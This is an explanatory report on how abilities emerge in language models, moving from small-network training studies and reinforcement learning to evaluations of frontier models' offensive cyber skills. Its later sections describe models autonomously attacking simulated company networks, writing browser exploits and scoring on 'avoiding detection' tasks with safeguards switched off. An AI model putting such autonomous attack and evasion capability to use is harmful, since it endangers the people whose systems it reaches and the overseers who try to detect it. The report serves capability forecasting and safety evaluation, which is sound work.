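Sudden changes are easier to find when researchers already know which skill to test. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to find them without choosing the skills in advance.

They tracked the loss on each token separately instead of averaging over all tokens. They then split the changes in each token's loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved. The second step helps when a prediction needs several skills, because progress on one may hide progress on another. If movement in one direction lowers the loss on many tokens at the same time, those tokens may depend on the same skill.

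The first test used a transformer with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers measured its loss every 20 steps. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digit's position in the answer, but no group isolated carrying, the step in which a 1 moves to the next column. Even in the group where carrying was most common, only 51% of tokens involved it.

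When the researchers also separated the directions of movement, they found a group in which 97% of the tokens involved carrying. About 36% of the groups had what they call a hidden breakthrough, which comes after the average loss has levelled off, compared with none when they used the ordinary loss curves.

The "breakthroughs" may not all have been sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues located each one at the point where progress accelerated most, and even a smooth curve has such a point. Some of the curves they plotted do show sharp changes, but the 36% figure is not an estimate of how many skills the network learned in a single step.

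They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They discarded the directions along which the loss got worse. Of the 26 that remained, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

In some cases, movement in a single direction reduced the loss on one group of tokens while increasing it on another. For example, the loss on noun phrases that rename something, as in "Paris, the capital", changed in the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking phrases in lists. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that such conflicts come from competition between skills. If so, they have found signs of competing strategies while using a method designed to detect discrete breakthroughs, although a conflict over parameters does not show that the model has two complete strategies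 for the same problem.

### Do models learn skills in the same order?

If chance partly determines when an ability appears, models might also differ in what they learn first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite idea. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a similar order, and that they usually learn simple skills before tasks that combine them.

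The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, one simple task was to turn "run" into "running", another was to put a word in capitals, and the composite task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about twenty checkpoints from each of several models. The models came from four families, had different training data, and ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

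The models acquired abilities in a similar order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, and translation and harder combinations tended to come later. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64.

The model also tended to learn composite tasks after their components. In 54 of 76 cases, it learned the composite task no earlier than either component. In the other 22, it learned the composite task before at least one supposed prerequisite, including three cases where it learned the composite task before both. If the order were random, the composite task would come last about a third of the time and first about a third of the time, leaving aside ties. The observed pattern is well beyond that.

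The agreement depends heavily on how one defines learning. When Liu, Sun and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation dropped to 0.50. They argue that this definition can be misleading, because a weak model may reach 80% of a very low score early. But the fixed pass mark can also be misleading, because the researchers grouped all the tasks that a model never learned at the end of its list. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect only which tasks were too hard for most models.

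Gradual learning could also produce a shared order. If accuracy rose smoothly on every task, but more slowly on the harder ones, models would still pass 80% on them in much the same order. The experiment also had too few checkpoints to distinguish a jump in accuracy from a fairly quick climb.

The researchers also found that tasks with similar internal representations had similar learning curves. Using these representations and the curves for other tasks, they predicted how accuracy on a composite task had changed during training. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. However, the representations came only from prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the researchers left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed. The method can therefore reconstruct how a model learned a task, but a developer cannot use it to predict whether a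 model will learn one.

The timing of abilities can vary randomly between training runs even when their order stays the same. In the experiment with sixteen output bits, the bits were equally difficult, and chance determined which the model learned first. The order is less likely to vary when tasks differ greatly in difficulty or build on one another. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a consistent order across different seeds. Its models learned to copy facts abruptly, and later learned more gradually to combine them and rule out wrong answers.

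Models can also learn a sequence of strategies for a single skill. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed four OLMo-2 models of different sizes as they learned to compare two things. All four began with a shortcut based on frequency and moved on to one based on position. The models with one and seven billion parameters kept using the position shortcut. The 13-billion-parameter model switched to a correct method after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so after about 400 billion. Since there was only one run at each size, it is unclear whether another seven-billion-parameter model would also have failed to switch.

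### Few runs and small models

Ten runs can show that onset varies, but they are too few to measure a probability precisely. Even with 200 runs, as in the addition experiment, an observed success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A difference of that size could matter a lot if the ability were dangerous. A developer who trains a model only once learns whether that run succeeded, but not how often other runs would.

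The experiments that combine several seeds with frequent checkpoints also use very small models. Google's PaLM, announced in 2022, had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied. The abilities tested were elementary, and none was dangerous. Some clearly switched on over a small part of training, at a time that depended partly on chance. It is still unknown whether an ability that combines hundreds of these elementary abilities would also switch on this way.

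## Inside trained networks: several methods at once

Researchers have to infer which method a small network uses, because it cannot explain its answers as the children in Siegler's studies could. They choose test items on which the candidate methods give different answers, as Zhao and colleagues did with the two rules for forming questions. They also change something inside the network and see which answers change.

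These interventions usually target a circuit, a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A researcher can switch a component off, or replace its activity or parameters with those from another input or checkpoint. If the component serves only one method, switching it off should spoil only the answers that method produces. Interventions can also reveal a method that never shows in the answers because a stronger one always overrides it.

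### Rival methods that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used both techniques on transformers with only two layers. Each training example contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character that the network had to label. The third character was always of the same kind as one of the first two. There were 12,800 kinds of character, and each kind kept the same label throughout training.

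A network can solve the task by in-context learning, which here means finding the earlier character that matches the third one and copying the label next to it. It can also remember which label goes with each kind of character. The networks developed a hybrid version of this second method, giving the remembered label only if it appeared somewhere in the example. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to "the memory method".

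In ordinary examples, both methods give the same answer. The "Flip" test separates them by swapping the two labels. Suppose character X had label 24 during training and character Y had label 25. In the test, the context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network must then label X. In-context learning gives 25, while the memory method gives 24. The score is 1 if the network always uses the label from the context and 0 if it always uses the memorized one.

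In-context learning dominated early in training. The Flip score then fell gradually past 50% to 0. Two further tests, each solvable by only one method, showed that both methods were present from about 3 million to 20 million training examples. By the end, the network had largely lost the ability to use unfamiliar labels. One would expect this kind of overlap and regression if strategies compete, although Singh and colleagues had designed the task so that both methods would work.

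Singh and colleagues then examined how the network carried out each method. For in-context learning, heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, so that each label picks up information about the character before it. Heads in the second layer attend to the label whose information matches the third character and copy that label to the output. For the memory method, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. The researchers suspect that these heads turn the label into something like a typical picture of its character, which the second layer can match in the same way, but they could not check this directly.

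The second layer therefore serves both methods. When the researchers put the final version of that layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the balance between the methods stopped changing.

Sharing a layer also let one method help the other. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on examples with reshuffled labels, so memorizing the labels was useless. The network took much longer to learn in-context learning, even though it no longer competed with memorization. When they supplied the second layer from the finished network, the new network learned in-context learning quickly.

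That layer might have been useful only because the finished network had once used in-context learning. The researchers therefore trained another network on examples that only the memory method could solve, and used its second layer instead. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million examples into training worked, but earlier and later ones did not. So a half-developed memory method can help in-context learning appear, while a fully developed one prevents it. The paper calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

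A small mathematical model reproduces the pattern. Let C be the error of the context method and M the error of the memory method. C depends on three lists of numbers, a, b and c, while M depends on d, b and c, so the methods share b and c. Training reduces

loss = (C + μ) × M + α × |a|² × |d|²

Because the errors are multiplied together, progress on either method lowers the loss. The last term penalizes keeping both a and d, and α sets the size of the penalty. If μ is above zero, even a perfect context method leaves some loss, so memory eventually replaces it. In the simulation, a has 20 numbers and d has 160, which makes the context method faster to learn. The context method's error falls first and then rises again as d develops.

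When μ is zero, the faster method should survive. To bring the real task closer to this case, Singh and colleagues made the matching character in each example identical to the third character, rather than another drawing of the same kind. In-context learning then persisted in both the small networks and 12-layer ones. A change in the training data can therefore determine which method a network ends up with, even when both methods solve the task.

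### Why a network changes its method

A network can learn a flexible method and later lose it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between how well a method predicts the training data and how complex it is.

In one of the three tasks, a transformer is given balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. A memorizing method predicts as if the urn were one of those used in training, while a generalizing method predicts as if it could contain any mixture of balls. Memorizing predicts the training data better, but it requires storing every urn, so it becomes more complex as the number of urns grows.

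In a made-up case, there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%. After a draw of three red balls and one blue, the memorizing method identifies the first urn as almost certainly the source and gives an 89% chance of another red ball. The generalizing method, which starts with every mixture equally likely, gives 67%.

With few training urns, the transformers behaved like the memorizing method, and with many they behaved like the generalizing one. In between, they generalized first and memorized later. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that simplicity matters most early in training, when the network has seen little data. As data accumulates, the memorizing method's better predictions outweigh its complexity. They also predict that the time before the switch to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks.

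They describe the network's prediction as a weighted average:

prediction = w × memorizing prediction + (1 − w) × generalizing prediction

In the made-up case, if w is 0.5, the network gives red a 78% chance, which neither method would give alone. With only three adjustable constants, the theory predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions the researchers had not used to set them. One method clearly dominated most of the time, but the change between methods can still be gradual because w can take any value between zero and one.

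### Small rules in language models

Complete methods can be hard to identify in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models solve problems like 226 − 68. They found that the models relied on many simple rules, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general procedure or a memorized table of answers.

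Between its attention layers, a transformer has layers of units called neurons. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, one neuron responded to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range a more likely output. Other neurons responded to patterns such as the first number being even. Many neurons can make the correct answer more likely at once, though no single one identifies it.

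For example, one rule might favour numbers from 150 to 180, another might favour numbers ending in 8, and a third might favour numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both favour 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 gets a boost from all three.

For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule cut accuracy on the problems it covered from 95% to 66% on average, and had less effect on other problems. When the model answered wrongly, it had relevant rules, but they gave the correct number too little support.

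Nikankin and colleagues also followed these neurons through the training of Pythia-6.9B, examining checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At the average checkpoint, neurons that kept their role until the end accounted for 79% of what the rules contributed. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, which makes it unlikely that the model had a separate backup method.

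The rules built up gradually, but the analysis began at the first checkpoint where the model was already good at arithmetic, so it does not establish whether the ability itself appeared abruptly. The result also fits neither account of learning well. The rules are not complete strategies that alternate, as a child's methods do, and no single rule is a skill that makes the difference between failure and success.

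In a broader study of how models predict words, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the models' word probabilities from three simple measures: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

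At their peak, the three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. This peak came early, when the models were mostly predicting common words. The fit then declined, especially in the largest models, which were by then doing better on standard tests. Even so, the measures explained at least half of the variation in every model after the first steps of training.

The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, and then those of longer sequences. Each resemblance rose, then faded while the next was growing, much like Siegler's waves. But these correlations cannot show that a model has a separate method for each sequence length. A single process that gradually uses more of the preceding text, as in the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, might produce the same curves. Any model that predicts text well will also tend to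 agree with the statistics of five-word sequences.

### A switch from position to meaning

Two methods can also compete without mixing. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed a single attention layer simple enough to calculate its best solution. The layer learns to imitate a target that combines tokens partly by their position in the sentence and partly by their content, which stands for meaning.

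With little training data, the solution with the lowest loss relies on position and captures none of the target's dependence on meaning. Once the amount of data passes a threshold, the lowest-loss solution relies on meaning instead. The threshold is higher when the target depends more on position. The change is perfectly sharp in the limit of very large networks and data sets, and simulations with networks of ordinary size came close to the calculations.

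A sharp change of this kind can happen without a jump in the training loss. Suppose that, as the data set grows, the loss of the position solution stays at 0.30 while that of the meaning solution falls steadily from 0.40 to 0.20. The meaning solution becomes the better one once its loss falls below 0.30, and the lowest available loss does not jump at that point. The layer's error on new examples does drop noticeably, however, so a developer who watched only the training loss could miss the change.

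The threshold is an amount of data, and the analysis compares finished solutions, not stages of one training run. In most of their simulations, Cui and colleagues started training close to the solution they wanted to reach. For the meaning solution, this required knowing the target in advance. From random starting points, training could end at either solution or get stuck elsewhere. The analysis does not establish a sudden change during training, although ScienceBlog's *AI Language Models Learn Like Children, Then Flip a Switch* presents the result that way. The article also compares the result to children learning to read, but the analysis uses two-token "sentences" of random numbers, which have little to do with how children learn to read.

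Even with these limits, the result is evidence that rival methods don't have to replace each other gradually. Attention layers can shift slowly from one method to another, as in Singh and colleagues' networks, but their best solution can also change all at once.

### Does reinforcement learning create new methods?

After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes what the model wrote in its successful attempts more likely. This training could improve the model by making a rare method common or by producing a new one. The first would be a clear case of learning through changes in frequency.

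Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model had before reinforcement learning began. They used a small Qwen2.5 model and an unfamiliar arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for numbers. Each problem gave a list of steps and either the starting number or the result, and asked for the other. They taught the model to work forwards through the steps, backwards from the end, or either way at random. Both methods can solve both kinds of problem, but each suits one kind much better.

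| Methods taught | Accuracy before reinforcement learning, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after it, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model with both methods began by choosing between them at random. It was nearly always right with the suitable method and about 60% of the time with the other, so its overall accuracy was about 80%. Most of its improvement came from learning, through reinforcement learning, to match the method to the problem. It also got better at carrying out the methods, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new ones. When they made 90% of the problems suitable for working forwards, the model came to use that method about 90% of the time. A change in how often a model uses a method can therefore reflect a change in the problems.

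Researchers do not know in advance which methods an ordinary model contains, so they usually compare its pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 fell.

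An example with two problems shows how both could happen. The original model solves each problem 20% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate has risen from 20% to 45%, but with 256 attempts per problem it now solves only one of them instead of both.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the model could solve every puzzle within 2,048 attempts both before and after training. Across all the tests of another model, 48 questions became solvable after training and 175 stopped being solvable. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model can miss a question that it solves once in several thousand attempts, but luck alone should produce about as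 many gains as losses.

Another problem is that a model can reach the right number by luck, through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that reinforcement learning then helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found that the original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 very hard questions it had answered correctly on one benchmark. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by chance is nearly impossible. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain all of their results. But pass@k only counts solved problems, so it cannot show whether a model solved them by the same method before and after training.

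There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning tends to rely on existing methods. In GRPO, a popular version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are too, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per group, a method that succeeds 1% of the time produces at least one success in about 8% of groups. At a success rate of 0.01%, about one group in 1,250 contains a success.

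Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by showing models worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability. In each of three rounds, they used about twenty solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while training with worked solutions raised it by 9.8. Here the new methods probably came from the worked solutions, and reinforcement learning made them reliable.

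A teacher may not be necessary. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots. They invented the programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen it before. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved none of the test problems, and ordinary reinforcement learning also failed. The researchers then gave the model partial credit for programs that passed some of the checks, and later rewarded only programs that passed all of them. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed, and the model eventually solved the whole set.

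This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an ability that many attempts beforehand would not reveal. It is weaker evidence that the final jump was the moment of discovery. Suppose that a model chooses between two methods with success rates p₁ and p₂, that it uses the better one on a share f of attempts, and that a single adjustable number controls the choice. Under the simplest form of reinforcement learning,

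speed at which f changes ∝ (p₁ − p₂) × f² × (1 − f)²

The better method spreads slowly while it is rare, because the model seldom uses it and small adjustments barely change the model's choice of method. Going from 1% to 10% of attempts takes about three and a half times as long as going from 10% to 90%. The success rate would stay flat and then jump, even though the method was there from the start. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, partial credit may have helped the model find the method, and the later jump may have happened as the method spread.

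*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a more detailed theory of such plateaus. It also cites research that may reconcile the two sides. According to that research, reinforcement learning adds real ability mainly when earlier training has left room for improvement and the problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Sun and colleagues likewise found that the outcome depends on the rewards, the data and task difficulty. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result.

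This difference could determine whether early testing detects a dangerous capability. If reinforcement learning only makes a rare method common, testers could find it before training by giving the model enough attempts. If training instead builds the method out of partial successes, all of those attempts might fail.

### How far the comparison with children goes

A model is most comparable to a child learning addition when it writes out its reasoning. Researchers can then often identify the method each attempt follows, and reinforcement learning can teach the model to choose a method that suits the problem, as children do.

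The comparison with children is weaker for answers that a network produces in one step. A child who adds 3 and 4 usually either counts or remembers the answer, but a network can average the predictions of two methods or add up the effects of hundreds of small rules. In that case, no single method produces the answer, so it makes little sense to ask what share of attempts used each one.

Methods also help each other differently in children and in networks. Children find correct answers by counting and later remember them, and they can still count when they meet an unfamiliar sum. In Singh and colleagues' networks, one method helped a competing method to appear and then replaced it. After that, the networks could no longer handle new labels.

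Children and models may differ most in how they discover new methods. Children in Siegler and Jenkins's study began counting up from the larger number on problems they could already solve, and the new method mainly saved them effort. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives no credit for saving effort. When the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero, so this training would not push a model that already counts from one without mistakes toward a shorter method.

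## How hazardous capabilities have appeared in frontier models

Researchers can train a small network hundreds of times and save every stage, but nobody outside the leading companies can watch a frontier model learn this way. Outside testers usually get a finished or nearly finished model and run it only a few times on each hard task. Cyber capability is unusually well documented, partly because AISI has tested successive models since 2023.

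### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's most demanding tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to take over without human help. The model starts with some access to the network and must find and carry out the rest of the attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on systems that control industrial equipment. Neither network has active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

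In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | Full attacks on "The Last Ones" | Full attacks on "Cooling Tower" |
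|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts per model leave a lot of room for luck. Two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint may not be twice as good as the first one at "The Last Ones". The change from none to three isn't conclusive either. If Opus 4.6 and the first checkpoint were equally good and had three successes between them, the checkpoint would have all three about 11% of the time. The change from none to six is much harder to put down to chance. If Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint were equally good and had six successes between them, the checkpoint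 would have all six about one time in 185.

The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full attacks. No full attacks were recorded before April, but the average number of steps completed was already well above zero. Opus 4.6 never finished an attack, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first step the model couldn't get past, a model that averaged 16 steps would get past each step about 95% of the time and complete the whole attack about 22% of the time. A model that averaged 22 steps would get past each step about 98% of the time and complete the attack about 46% of the time. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which averaged 16 and 22 steps respectively, completed it in only 0% and 30% of attempts. These lower rates could be due to chance, but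 they would also be expected if the hardest steps come late in the attack.

Other results suggest that the ability to complete the attack has several parts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, it did about as well as Opus 4.6. On "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI says such a stall could mean that the model lacks the skill for a particular step or that it can't keep a long plan going.

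A rise in the average number of steps completed is evidence against a single indivisible hacking skill, but not against the discrete-skill account as a whole, because the quantization model allows for partial progress on a task that needs several skills. Steadily improving execution would also raise the average. Distinguishing between these two explanations would require separate success rates for each step, measured at several checkpoints of one model.

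### Limits on attempts and tokens

Older models had fewer chances to show a rare success. AISI gave Opus 4.5 and two other models from late 2025 only five attempts each at the full budget of 100 million tokens, plus fifteen attempts that stopped at 10 million. A model that succeeds in 10% of long attempts would still fail all five 59% of the time. These models usually completed so few steps that they were probably not close to finishing the attack, but their lack of successes doesn't rule out a low success rate.

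A limit on tokens can also create a jump in the success rate. Suppose one model always needs 120 million tokens to finish an attack, and its successor needs 80 million. With a limit of 100 million, the first model never succeeds and the second always does, although the second uses only a third fewer tokens. In practice, the number of tokens varies between attempts, which would make the jump more gradual.

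*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that these limits matter a great deal in cyber tests. It used results from ten models, released over the year to April 2026, on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The exceptions were the oldest model, which seemed unable to get further, and Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

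In the same research, McFadyen and colleagues distinguish two ways a newer model can improve. It can solve tasks that older models could not, which they call reach, or succeed more often on tasks within its reach, which they call reliability. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved in both, with the largest gains on the harder tasks.

The reliability result fits poorly with skills that switch from never working to nearly always working. Models solved a task on some attempts and failed on others, and their successors failed less often. The reach result is harder to interpret, because a task counted as within reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. A task with a true success rate of 10% would meet this threshold 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% would meet it 81% of the time. A gradual rise from 10% to 50% would therefore usually look as if a new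 ability had appeared.

### Rare successes on the same targets

Five or ten attempts are too few to show whether successes were rare before they became common. Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser provides better evidence because it involved several hundred attempts by the older model. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one.

In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. It was much worse at exploiting them, producing a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic. The following month, the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and had partial success 29 more times.

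If "several hundred" means at least 300, Opus 4.6 succeeded on less than 0.7% of its attempts. A tester who made ten attempts would almost certainly have seen none succeed and might well have concluded that the model lacked the ability. The count for Mythos Preview is not a success rate, but even if the model had made a thousand attempts, its rate would be 18%, more than 25 times that of Opus 4.6.

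This is the clearest case in the cyber record of rare successes coming before common ones, as the overlapping-strategies account predicts. It also fits the mixed account, which would place the discovery at some point before Opus 4.6 was finished. It doesn't fit a strict version of the discrete-skill account, in which the older model could not write such exploits at all.

Part of the improvement could, however, come from a better set-up, because Anthropic turned the experiment into a standard test only after the attempts by Opus 4.6. *Firefox 147*, which describes that test, says the model receives a test program and 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. It would still be surprising if the set-up explained a difference of this size.

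An overall success rate also cannot distinguish a method that works occasionally on every vulnerability from one that works reliably on only a few. If both early successes involved the same unusually easy vulnerability, Opus 4.6 may have been reliable on that one and unable to exploit the others. The older model would then already have had the method for one case, and the later change would have been that the method covered more cases. Baherwani and colleagues saw something like this in small models, which learned to solve different examples of the same task at different times.

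The order in which the abilities to find and exploit vulnerabilities appeared fits the discrete-skill account better. Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but could hardly exploit them, so these were at least partly separate skills, and a complete attack needs both. But the warning was short, with only about a month between Anthropic's report that its model was poor at writing exploits and its report that the next one was good at it.

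### Fifteen tests in one index

Scores on a single test can jump for reasons specific to that test, so the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen public cyber tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

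If models acquire skills separately and at different times, an index like this should be smoother than its parts, much as the average loss is. A gain of seven months would then mean that many skills appeared together, or that they all depended on something more general, such as the ability to stay on track during long tasks. But the interval is wide, and if the gain were three months, Mythos Preview would be no further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5.

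The choice of tests affects the size of the gap. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on two of the older tests, and a test that a model has nearly mastered can't show how much better the model is. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be near this point. Much of the gain in Epoch AI's index came from newer, harder tests and from AISI's networks. Without these, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked much more alike.

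Most of the tests report the success rate on a single attempt, but a few use pass@8, pass@12 or pass@16, which count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 15% success rate on a single attempt would have a pass@8 of 73%. One of the tests that contributed most to the gain, on flaws in financial software, uses pass@8. Scores that allow several attempts start rising earlier than single-attempt scores and reach the ceiling earlier.

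Epoch AI had results for two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version, an internal checkpoint, was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. A good part of the seven-month lead therefore appeared between two checkpoints of the same model. With results for only those two, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

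Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding vulnerabilities. At 21 organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to a project for securing important software. More attempts find more flaws even if the model is no better, so the increase could come from the extra spending.

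Some evidence supports this explanation. The security company AISLE says that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also found only one minor vulnerability, and raised four false alarms, in curl, which had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools. The apparent jump in finding flaws may therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to the model.

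### From none to all on "Zero Energy"

The sharpest recorded change came in December 2026 on "Zero Energy", the network mentioned at the beginning of this report. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and AISI did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

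A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts about 5% of the time, so twelve out of twelve doesn't prove that a model never fails. Even so, a change from no successes to nearly all between two models is what the discrete-skill account predicts.

The two successful models may also have used a new method. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its networks before. It resembles the hypothetical example of a model that stops relying on published attack tools and starts looking for unknown flaws.

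However, AISI's earlier networks contained a planted weakness, so models had less reason to do original research in them. Children in Siegler and Jenkins's study used their better method far more often once they met problems on which the old one was tedious. A harder network might bring out an existing method in the same way. The best evidence would be the transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts. If Sol also formed hypotheses and built tools, but made mistakes along the way, the method was not new in GPT-6 Astra.

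Two test conditions make the result harder to interpret. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is sensible for measuring what they can do but means the scores do not describe the public versions. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which may have removed a step that would have stopped some attempts.

Successful runs kept getting faster and cheaper after the success rate reached its ceiling, which would matter to an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have indistinguishable success rates, but they differ in time and cost. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

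### The same two models on easier and harder tests

The jump on "Zero Energy" can be compared with results from three other sets of tests that the security company Irregular ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used short tasks on particular skills, ten long scenarios with several stages, and 226 challenges involving real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular sorted these challenges in advance by expected difficulty.

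| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems: hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems: elite | 0% | 0% |
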